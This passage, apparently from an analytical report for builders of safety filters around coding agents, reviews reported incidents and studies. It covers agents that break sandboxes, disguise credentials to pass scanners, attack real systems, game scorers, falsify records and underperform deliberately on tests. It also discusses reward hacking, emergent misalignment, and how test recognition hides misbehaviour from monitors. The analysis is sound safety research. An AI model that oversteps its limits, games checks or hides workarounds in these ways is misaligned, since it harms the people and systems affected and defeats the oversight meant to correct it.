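With m at 17%, this gives 17% if the agent never retries, 20% if it retries after a fifth of refusals, 27% if it retries after half of them, and 43% if it always retries. The single-attempt figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for an agent that seldom retries.

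However, the attempts are probably not independent. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were misjudgments about the user's consent. The user's ambiguous sentence stays in the conversation whichever command the agent tries, so the classifier will tend to make the same judgment each time. If its judgments were perfectly correlated, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes would stay at 17%.

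A mixture is more plausible. Suppose that for 10% of dangerous goals the classifier has misread the user's consent and lets every attempt through, and that for the other 90% each attempt has an independent chance q of passing. To keep the overall rate for one attempt at 17%, q must be about 7.8%. The chance that at least one of three attempts passes is then 0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − 0.922³), or about 29%. A refusal is also more informative here, because it shows that the classifier has not misread the consent, so the next attempt has only a 7.8% chance of passing.

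Deliberate variation, by contrast, raises the chance that a command passes. If an agent learned from each refusal, so that its chances on successive attempts were 17%, 30% and 50% (invented figures), at least one would pass with probability 1 − 0.83 × 0.70 × 0.50, or 71%. A denylist always gives the same command the same verdict, so after a refusal an agent can get past it only by changing the command. A classifier might resist variation somewhat better, since its input includes the agent's earlier tool calls and it could detect repeated attempts at the same result, but Anthropic gives no miss rate for second or third attempts. The true chance that at least one of three attempts passes could therefore be well below or well above 43%.

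### Five reports of agents that went past a limit

It is harder to establish how often agents retry in practice. Several recent reports describe agents that continued after a refusal, in settings from ordinary software work to hacking exercises with safeguards switched off.

The overeager behavior that Anthropic documented in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a developer's report on how it tested a model) is the evidence closest to ordinary coding. Anthropic's examples come from software work inside the company, and it doesn't mention any safeguard being turned off. In two of them, the agent was responding to an obstacle, once by searching for other credentials and once by retrying a deployment without its safety check. These cases apply almost unchanged to a developer's session. But an incident log leaves out the sessions in which an agent met an obstacle and stopped, so we can't calculate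 a retry rate from it.

OpenAI's July 2026 account also involves technical work, and its model faced working safeguards. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and was using it internally on a limited basis. In one case, an evaluation required the model to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked for results on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on publishing when the sandbox stopped them.

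In another task, the same model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. When a scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner and tried again.

OpenAI paused access to the model, then added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can halt it. In replays of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model started a second agent session with permission checks turned off, although it didn't need to. A team that relies on a command filter might reasonably take that more seriously than OpenAI did. The report's findings apply fairly well to long coding sessions, although the model was unreleased and OpenAI gives no rates.

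The incident of 20 September 2026 happened during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. After its searches failed and a filter blocked its direct request to a public chatbot, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question a chatbot. OpenAI had not switched off the restrictions. Training already penalized this behavior, which suggests that a penalty doesn't remove it quickly.

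Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) adds that the agent never identified the person and that it asked for more information. Someone who read only the end of that log would have counted the session as "asked".

Monitoring flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, but the expected automatic stop did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI restarted its frontier training on October 1 after a security overhaul that barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The incident is weaker evidence about the models customers use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, and OpenAI abandoned this model.

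The numbers in AISI's *Incident Report* come from a hacking exercise with 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

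Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. The 21% is not a dependable rate, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid real targets, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents attacked real targets in that setting. He is probably right about the attacks, since the task was to hack and nothing confined the agents to the exercise. The agent's response to the challenged code is harder to explain that way,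 because a person had already objected by then. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and it could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

AISI later tested the same kind of behavior entirely in simulation. The models were assigned a security test that did not include a supply-chain attack, which inserts malicious code into software that other people depend on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security. The cyber classifiers were off again. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model also received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which gave it a reason to try something new. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model may behave differently if it notices it is in a simulation.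 The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would do this when a developer asks for a bug fix.

By contrast, OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports that in the company's own tests the model was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports that one of these evaluations produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 simulated tasks, against 73 for Sol. The flagged cases included altering a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard.

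Both results can be true, because AISI chose a situation in which the permitted routes had failed, while OpenAI's simulation covered a wide range of tasks, most of which probably gave the model no reason to break a rule. Astra's rate in OpenAI's simulation is about 6 in 10,000 tasks. If one task in a hundred contained a refusal and all the flagged cases arose there, the rate per refusal would be about 6%. A builder needs the rate per refusal, which neither source gives.

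These models are already somewhat dated. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. That test measured ability, so it bears on how likely an agent's attempt after a refusal is to succeed, but not on how often agents make such attempts.

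AISI's study of cheating is more relevant to how often agents retry after a refusal. Every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not do so more often. AISI attributes much of the variation to how each developer trained its models. A new model may therefore retry less often than the one it replaces and still be more dangerous when it does.

### Accident, attack or something else

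Writers disagree about what to call these cases. When an agent deletes something in its way, Anthropic calls it overeager behavior and stresses that there is no hostile reasoning behind it. That makes a workaround similar to an accident. OpenAI treats any behavior that circumvents restrictions as misalignment. *Why Command-Line Filters Can't Stop AI Agents* uses stronger language, describing an "adversarial dynamic" in which the agent builds disguised commands to defeat the filter.

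Some of this is a difference in vocabulary. Anthropic reserves "misaligned" for an agent with a goal of its own, so OpenAI's model with the disguised credential could be overeager in Anthropic's terms and misaligned in OpenAI's. AISI avoids the problem by using "cheating" for out-of-scope or prohibited actions that reach a goal by a shortcut or workaround, without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

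A workaround can be called an accident in the sense that the agent is serving the user and has misjudged what the user would accept. It differs from a plain accident because the agent keeps pursuing the same result after the refusal has warned it. The same blog post describes a plain accident from late 2025, in which Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a user's whole drive because a deletion command pointed to the wrong directory. A warning that named the directory would probably have prevented this, since erasing the drive did not help the agent with its task.

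An agent that looks for a command the filter will allow could be called adversarial, because it behaves toward the filter as an attacker would. The label is correct for assessing the filter's performance but less accurate as a description of the agent. An attacker would hide the attempt and would not stop when told to, whereas OpenAI's model announced what it was doing.

A third category seems best for classifying sessions, because a reader can see in a log that an agent sought a refused result by another route, but usually can't tell why. The category also covers exactly the cases in which a refusal has made the independence claim false, whatever the agent's motive.

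How worrying a case in that category is depends partly on whether the agent hides its workaround and whether it continues after someone states the limit more clearly. Users can object to a workaround only if they know about it, so an agent that edits its earlier posts to look innocent takes away that chance. If the agent had misjudged what the user would accept, a clearer instruction should stop it. AISI tested this with GPT-6 Astra by rewriting the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. The model still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for those remaining attacks, though if the model suspected it was in a simulation, it might have thought the rule did not matter.

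### Whether giving a reason helps

*Why Command-Line Filters Can't Stop AI Agents* claims that an agent refused without a reason learns only that something blocked it, so it tries another way. The post recommends saying whether the method, the goal or a missing permission was the problem, so that the agent can correct the right thing. Many filter designers seem to agree. The post gives examples of refusals that give reasons but no measurements, and no published experiment appears to have compared workaround rates with and without reasons.

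The claim is plausible for an agent that has made a mistake, but an overeager one may mostly learn from the reason what the filter looks for. In OpenAI's scanner case, for example, the model's next attempt addressed exactly the feature that had triggered the block. AISI's rewritten instructions, the closest thing to a test of clearer limits, did not eliminate the behavior. But they were given in advance, so they show little about explanations given after a refusal.

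A team with its own filter could test the claim directly by running an agent in a disposable environment on tasks whose obvious solution triggers a refusal. The team would randomly vary the refusal message: no explanation, a reason and a safer alternative, or a reason and an instruction to ask the user before seeking the same result another way. Someone who doesn't know which message the agent received would then classify each session by its result.

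The experiment need not be large. To detect a fall in the workaround rate from 20% to 10% with the usual standards (80% power at the 5% significance level), each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

sessions, counting only the first refusal in each. The team should repeat it when the model changes, because the effect of a reason probably depends on the model's training as much as on the wording. If the message with a reason lowers the share of workarounds but raises the success rate of those that remain, the filter could let through as much harm as before, so the experiment has to record both.

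## Judging what reward hacking implies for the filter

How an agent responds to a refusal depends partly on which responses scored well in training. Developers train coding models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (such as a test suite or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score approximates what the developer wants, but an attempt can score highly without achieving it. For example, an agent can make tests pass by repairing the program or by finding a copy of the expected output.

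### How training can reward getting around a restriction

Suppose a task forbids internet access, and the model either respects this or looks for a way online. Let h be the probability that it breaks the restriction, q its average score when it does, and p its average score when it doesn't. The overall average is J = hq + (1 − h)p. If a parameter θ controls h through the usual logistic formula, h = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), training moves θ in proportion to

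dJ/dθ = h(1 − h)(q − p)

The model therefore becomes more likely to break the restriction whenever q exceeds p. The wording of the restriction doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects the update only if the grader penalizes violations. The factor h(1 − h) is tiny for a behavior the model almost never tries, so a bad habit can grow slowly for a long time before anyone notices it.

The pressure is strongest when the permitted route cannot succeed. Then p is zero, and the update can reinforce only a violation that happens to work. Developers create such tasks by accident. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive while its internet access was blocked. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept working and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through another service.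 In a different task, the agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no function for this. The agent gained administrator rights, changed the time and received a positive score. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common over the course of a training run.

A penalty helps if the grader detects violations often enough. If it detects a share d of them and gives each of those a score of −c, breaking the restriction still pays as long as

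(1 − d)q − dc > p

With q and c at 1 and p at 0, the grader has to catch more than half of all violations before they stop raising the expected score. But d also changes during training, because undetected violations earn the best scores and training reinforces whatever made them hard to detect.

A command filter in the training environment can have the same effect. Suppose the only way to finish a task is a deletion that the filter should block, and the filter stops 90 out of 100 attempts. The 90 blocked attempts get no reward and the other 10 get full reward, so training reinforces only the commands that the filter missed. The model becomes more likely to produce whatever distinguished those 10 commands from the others, perhaps only the way they were written. This can happen without the model representing the filter as a filter. If the developer then ships the same filter with the model,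 the filter will probably miss more than 10% of the commands it should block from that model.

Ending the attempt with a low score after any refusal would only partly solve the problem. It would teach the model to avoid refusals, but the model could do that either by choosing a safer action or by rewriting the same action in a form the filter allows. A grader has to check what happened to the files to tell which the model did.

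A filter that a builder adds after training is less vulnerable, because the model has had no chance to learn its particular gaps. But the model could still carry over a general habit of seeking reward. OpenAI's alignment researchers call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its belief about what a grader rewards, and they count a monitor in deployment as a possible grader. Partly trained versions of several frontier models have reasoned about what the grader would reward without special prompting. A model with this habit might treat a refusal as feedback on the form of its command, even if it did not encounter the filter in training.

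### What METR's cheating figures measure

People use evidence of reward hacking to support three claims, and each has different consequences for a filter:

- The model cheats on tests. The user gets work that only looks finished, but a filter against destructive commands would usually have no reason to intervene.
- The model disregards limits in order to finish a task. This contradicts the independence claim.
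- Cheating in training generalizes to broader misalignment, so that the model deceives or sabotages in situations unlike the ones where it learned to cheat. This contradicts the intent claim.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. A developer might be pleased if an agent found an existing fix that way, and OpenAI admits that the boundary is hard to draw in training.

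The best-known measurement of cheating on tests comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled human) that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

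| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of what the model can do. It also reports that it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it doesn't publish the rate.

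The rate can't be worked out from the table either. The last estimate is at least 24 times the first, but that ratio doesn't measure how often the model cheated, because the 50% point depends largely on the longest tasks, and there are few of them. In an invented example, a suite of 200 tasks includes 10 very long ones, and the model solves 4 of those properly, cheats on 4 and fails 2. Its success rate on the long tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. That difference moves the 50% point a long way, although the model cheated on only 2% of the suite. Consistent with this, discarding the real cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

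METR adds that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A filter builder can conclude that a widely used model cheats often enough to spoil a careful measurement, especially on tasks near the limit of its ability. The result doesn't give a rate for ordinary sessions or for responses to refusals. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. These cases show that the behavior recurs, but they don't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from.

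### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case of models disregarding limits to finish a task happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents got past both restrictions. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

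Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

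The agents had worked out early how to produce the answers ExploitGym asks for. But they had also read the published description of the evaluation and expected the scorer to disqualify an answer obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead names looking up solutions online as a primary driver. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI also writes that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answer.

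OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer. The agents attacked another company to satisfy a rule that wasn't in force, and their scores didn't improve. A builder therefore can't rule out this kind of behavior by confirming that a task doesn't reward it, because the agent's belief about what counts as success may be enough to cause it.

Impossible tasks played a large part. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus (0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board.

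A command filter can also make a task impossible. If the only practical way to fix a build involves a command that the filter blocks, the agent has no permitted solution, much like an agent stuck on one of the 198. False alarms create more of these cases, so a filter that blocks too much may cause some of the workarounds it is supposed to prevent, unless the agent has an acceptable way to stop and report the problem.

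The conditions were very different from those on a developer's laptop, though. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the software and system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) that customers get. In preliminary tests, the automatic reviewer in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session that OpenAI checked. These results are good evidence that the surrounding instructions strongly affect how a model acts on the habits it has learned, but they are less useful for forecasting because OpenAI measured a failure it already knew about.

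Some agents declined to take part, including one that wrote that the attack was clearly unethical. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in. One agent recognized that its task did not cover Hugging Face's systems and held back, then continued when another agent posted "GO". A filter that looks only at the command could not detect that the agent had treated another agent's message as permission.

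### Whether "accident" fits harm done for a score

Willison called the incident an "accidental attack", and OpenAI describes the models' actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation. Both descriptions are accurate about the company's intent, since no employee told the models to attack anyone.

They are less accurate about the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized the activity was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Unlike an agent that makes an honest mistake, they had the relevant facts. Their one false belief was about the scorer, and correcting it would have removed their reason for the attack without telling them anything new about whether it was allowed.

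Anthropic has moved away from describing a similar case as an accident. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, broke into real systems because of a misconfigured test environment. It said then that these were closer to operational failures, since the models kept stating that everything around them was a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now calls part of the behavior recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

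Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting the models partway through the original sessions with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Stronger hints that the systems were real made this model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

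A filter's refusal message is also added evidence, so these results give some idea of which agents it would stop. It would probably help with an agent like Opus 4.7, whose error was mostly about permission, but much less with one like Mythos 5, which already had good reasons to stop and explained them away.

"Recklessness" is a better word than "accident" for harm an agent causes while pursuing a score. The harm is a side effect, as in an accident, but the agent chooses the action that causes it and has some warning of the risk. The word is also consistent with the fact that none of the Claude models pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

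Recklessness doesn't necessarily defeat a classifier. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's reasoning, and the monitor's failure is a fairly strong argument for keeping it that way.

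### Whether cheating spreads into sabotage

Reckless pursuit of a task is still narrower than general misalignment. The main evidence that the first can lead to the second is a study Anthropic published in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also became deceptive and attempted sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces other kinds.

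The sabotage appeared in the kind of agent work that command filters protect. When the researchers used the model in Claude Code on a project for detecting misbehavior, it tried in a minority of trials to weaken the code it was supposed to write. A denylist or a check on shell commands would probably miss such sabotage, because it is an ordinary file edit.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations improved the model's answers in chat but left much of the misalignment in agent tasks. Three other measures worked better: stopping the cheating itself, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but the cheating led to less sabotage and deception. Strict instructions not to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely.

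This result makes sense because, when the instructions forbid cheating but the grader rewards it, training reinforces disobedience along with cheating. When the instructions permit cheating, the model learns to exploit the grader without learning to ignore the people giving instructions. The same reasoning may apply to a filter in a training environment. A model that repeatedly earns points by getting past a refusal learns to disobey as well as to write commands the filter misses, so a leaky filter could do more harm to the model's training than no filter.

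The study shows that the spread can happen, but not that it usually does. Anthropic supplied the hints and chose environments that it knew were open to cheating. A later replication attempt outside a company's production training, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reports the effect but qualifies it with "some" in the title. The incidents of 2026 don't add much evidence of the spread either. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive, and some falsified parts of their own records, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues read, they were always trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a human.

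On present evidence, a builder should accept that models do disregard limits, at least under pressure, and that broader misalignment has been shown to be possible. Cheating for a score doesn't establish whether a model might also hide goals of its own.

### Whether better training can remove the behavior

Developers reply that these are training faults they can fix. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

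Rewarding a safe stop is a sound idea because it lowers the detection rate the grader needs. If stopping on an impossible task earns a score s instead of zero, the earlier inequality becomes (1 − d)q − dc > s, and a violation has the higher expected score only while that holds. With q and c at 1 and s at 0.5, the grader needs to detect just over a quarter of violations, down from just over half. But somebody has to know which tasks are impossible. If every stop earned 0.5, the model would have an unwanted incentive to give up on any task it expected to solve less than half the time.

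The newest figures are encouraging. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident with a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic also found that its production models have become less prone to the slanted reasoning behind the incident, and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduces such reasoning.

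This may not be a steady downward trend. Mythos 5 was an outlier even among Anthropic's own models, so its successors would probably have looked better whatever the company did. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure is hard to apply to real systems. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training and did not find one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests but worse in AISI's simulation, so a builder can't assume that the next release will have a lower rate.

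It is also unclear how long a correction lasts. Anthropic tested whether Claude could devise training methods to repair alignment failures. The results were encouraging, but the failures were narrower than those in real products, and the experiment did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is where cheating tends to develop. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also raises the concern that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model treated this way would behave well in most tests but badly when some feature of the situation resembled its original training.

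If future models showed much less misbehavior, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was so obvious, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It praised OpenAI for not penalizing what the model writes in its reasoning, since such penalties would give the model an incentive to conceal its intentions.

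The observed rate of violations is the true rate multiplied by the share that reviewers detect. Suppose an older model breaks limits in 10% of difficult sessions and reviewers catch 90% of those violations, for an observed rate of 9%. A newer model breaks limits in only 5% of difficult sessions, but training has made its violations harder to recognize, and reviewers catch 30% of them, for an observed rate of 1.5%. The newer model appears to break limits one-sixth as often as the older one when it actually breaks them half as often, and undetected violations have risen from 1% of difficult sessions to 3.5%.

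## Judging what situational awareness changes

A low observed rate of violations can understate how often they happen, because reviewers miss some or because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched. Situational awareness covers several kinds of knowledge, which affect a command filter in different ways.

### Four things a model may know

| What the model knows | How it can find out | What it could do if it wants a blocked result |
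|---|---|---|
| A filter exists | A refusal, or a settings file | Expect some commands to fail |
| What the filter blocks | The reasons given in refusals, or published rules | Choose commands with the rules in mind |
| Whether anyone reads the logs | Its instructions, or the lack of any response | Decide whether to report the action or hide it |
| Whether the session is a test | Artificial details in the task | Behave well only during tests |

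Knowing what the filter blocks affects the miss rate most directly. A model may have read dcg's public rules in training, and dcg's refusals are designed to explain why a command was blocked. Knowing whether anyone reads the logs doesn't help a model get a command through, but it can affect what the model tells the user afterwards. Recognizing a test doesn't change how the filter works, but it makes the test results much weaker evidence that the filter can be trusted.

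None of this knowledge gives a model a reason to want the blocked result. Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous commands from a model that pays it no attention, and 60% from one that chooses its commands with the filter in mind (both figures are invented). If the model makes such a choice for a share g of its dangerous actions, the overall miss rate is

0.10(1 − g) + 0.60g

This is 10.5% when g is 1% and 20% when g is 20%. Better knowledge of the filter raises the 60%, but g depends on the model's training and instructions.

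OpenAI has measured something close to g. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model judges commands that would run outside the sandbox. Each denial includes an instruction to avoid similar actions. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), every session started just after such a denial, so the model's context showed that a filter existed and roughly what it would block. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get past the denial, while GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried in 5% of sessions, nearly always by retrying a similar command.

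In a companion test, the barrier came from the work environment, for example as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of sessions and Astra in 19%. The models knew about the barrier in both tests, so knowledge can't explain why Sol's rate was about 13 times as high in the companion test. The explicit instruction in the Auto-review denial may explain some of the difference, and so may the low stakes of most tasks in the companion test.

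### When a model recognizes a test

Astra's perfect record after denials should reassure people who rely on a filter only if the model would behave the same way on a developer's laptop. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, weakens the case for the accident-only assumption because much of that case rests on good behavior in tests before release. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could have the same record as one that always behaves well.

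In a September 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI found direct evidence that recognition changes behavior. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of written principles before acting. The principles prohibited covert actions and required the models to share their reasoning and raise conflicts between principles with a human. A covert action meant deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, for instance by secretly breaking a rule.

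The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but some serious misbehavior remained.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test of their alignment. To find out whether this recognition affected the models' behavior, the researchers edited the reasoning so that it either identified a test or did not, then let the models continue. The models took fewer covert actions when the reasoning identified a test than when it didn't. Apollo and OpenAI therefore could not rule out that recognition had produced part of the improvement. The experiment shows the direction of the effect, but not how much of the thirtyfold fall came from the principles and how much from the recognition.

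Awareness also grew without anti-scheming training. In a separate run of reinforcement learning for general capability, the share of test sessions in which the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. Developers will keep training models this way because it makes them more useful, so filter builders can expect later models to recognize more tests, even if nobody wants them to.

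A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look less capable than it is. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a chemistry test from OpenAI and Apollo's 2025 work in which a hidden note said that high-scoring models would be deleted. o3 worked out all the answers correctly, then failed the test on purpose. A team testing whether a model can get past its filter could be misled in the same way.

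Changing suppliers would probably not avoid the problem for long. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that a Singapore-based research lab found evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from near zero to almost the level of US models within months.

### How far a test can understate evasion

Suppose a model evades the filter in 1% of real sessions. It recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those, and in the other 20% it behaves as it does in real use. The evasion rate in testing is then

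0.01 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.002

or 0.2%. Over 10,000 test sessions, the testers would see about 20 evasions, while the same number of real sessions would contain about 100. Running more tests doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.2%.

If the model recognizes a share a of tests, the real rate is the tested rate divided by 1 − a. The tested rate has to be doubled when the model recognizes half of the tests, multiplied by 5 at 80%, and multiplied by 20 at 95%. The correction therefore becomes most sensitive to errors in a just when recognition is common. It also can't be applied to a result of zero, which is what OpenAI found for Astra after Auto-review denials. (How many clean sessions a team needs is a separate question.)

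The example assumes that models always behave perfectly when they recognize a test, which is too pessimistic for some models and too simple for others. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the auditing model tried to provoke misbehavior. Recognizing a test typically made the models act more safely, but it sometimes led them to misbehave, in which case testing could overstate the problem.

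### Estimating how many tests a model recognizes

A builder needs a value for *a* to use the correction, and developers usually estimate it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. OpenAI did this for its simulation of internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. The figure was 0.76% in the original sessions, in which a mix of models did real work.

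If these figures captured all of the awareness, they would hardly affect the comparison. Dividing Astra's 34 flags by 1 − 0.096 gives about 38, and the same correction for Sol's 73 gives about 75. For awareness to explain the entire difference between the models, Astra would have had to recognize

1 − 34/75 ≈ 55%

of the tasks, nearly six times as many as its reasoning suggests. OpenAI also compared only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is fairly good evidence that Astra really does overstep less often than Sol in ordinary coding.

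Tests designed to tempt a model into misbehavior are easier to recognize than replays of ordinary work. Apollo ran Astra in six such environments. At the second-highest reasoning setting, it found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the model so often recognized the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

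The counts also depend on models writing down what they recognize. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, checked this assumption in six models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. They looked for a direction in each model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates test prompts from ordinary conversation. They built this direction from 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator.

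In all six models, the direction could distinguish honesty-test questions from real users' messages at some layer. Given one random prompt of each kind, the best layer ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But another model classified at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test as showing no sign of evaluation awareness. The internal signal also barely predicted which responses would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

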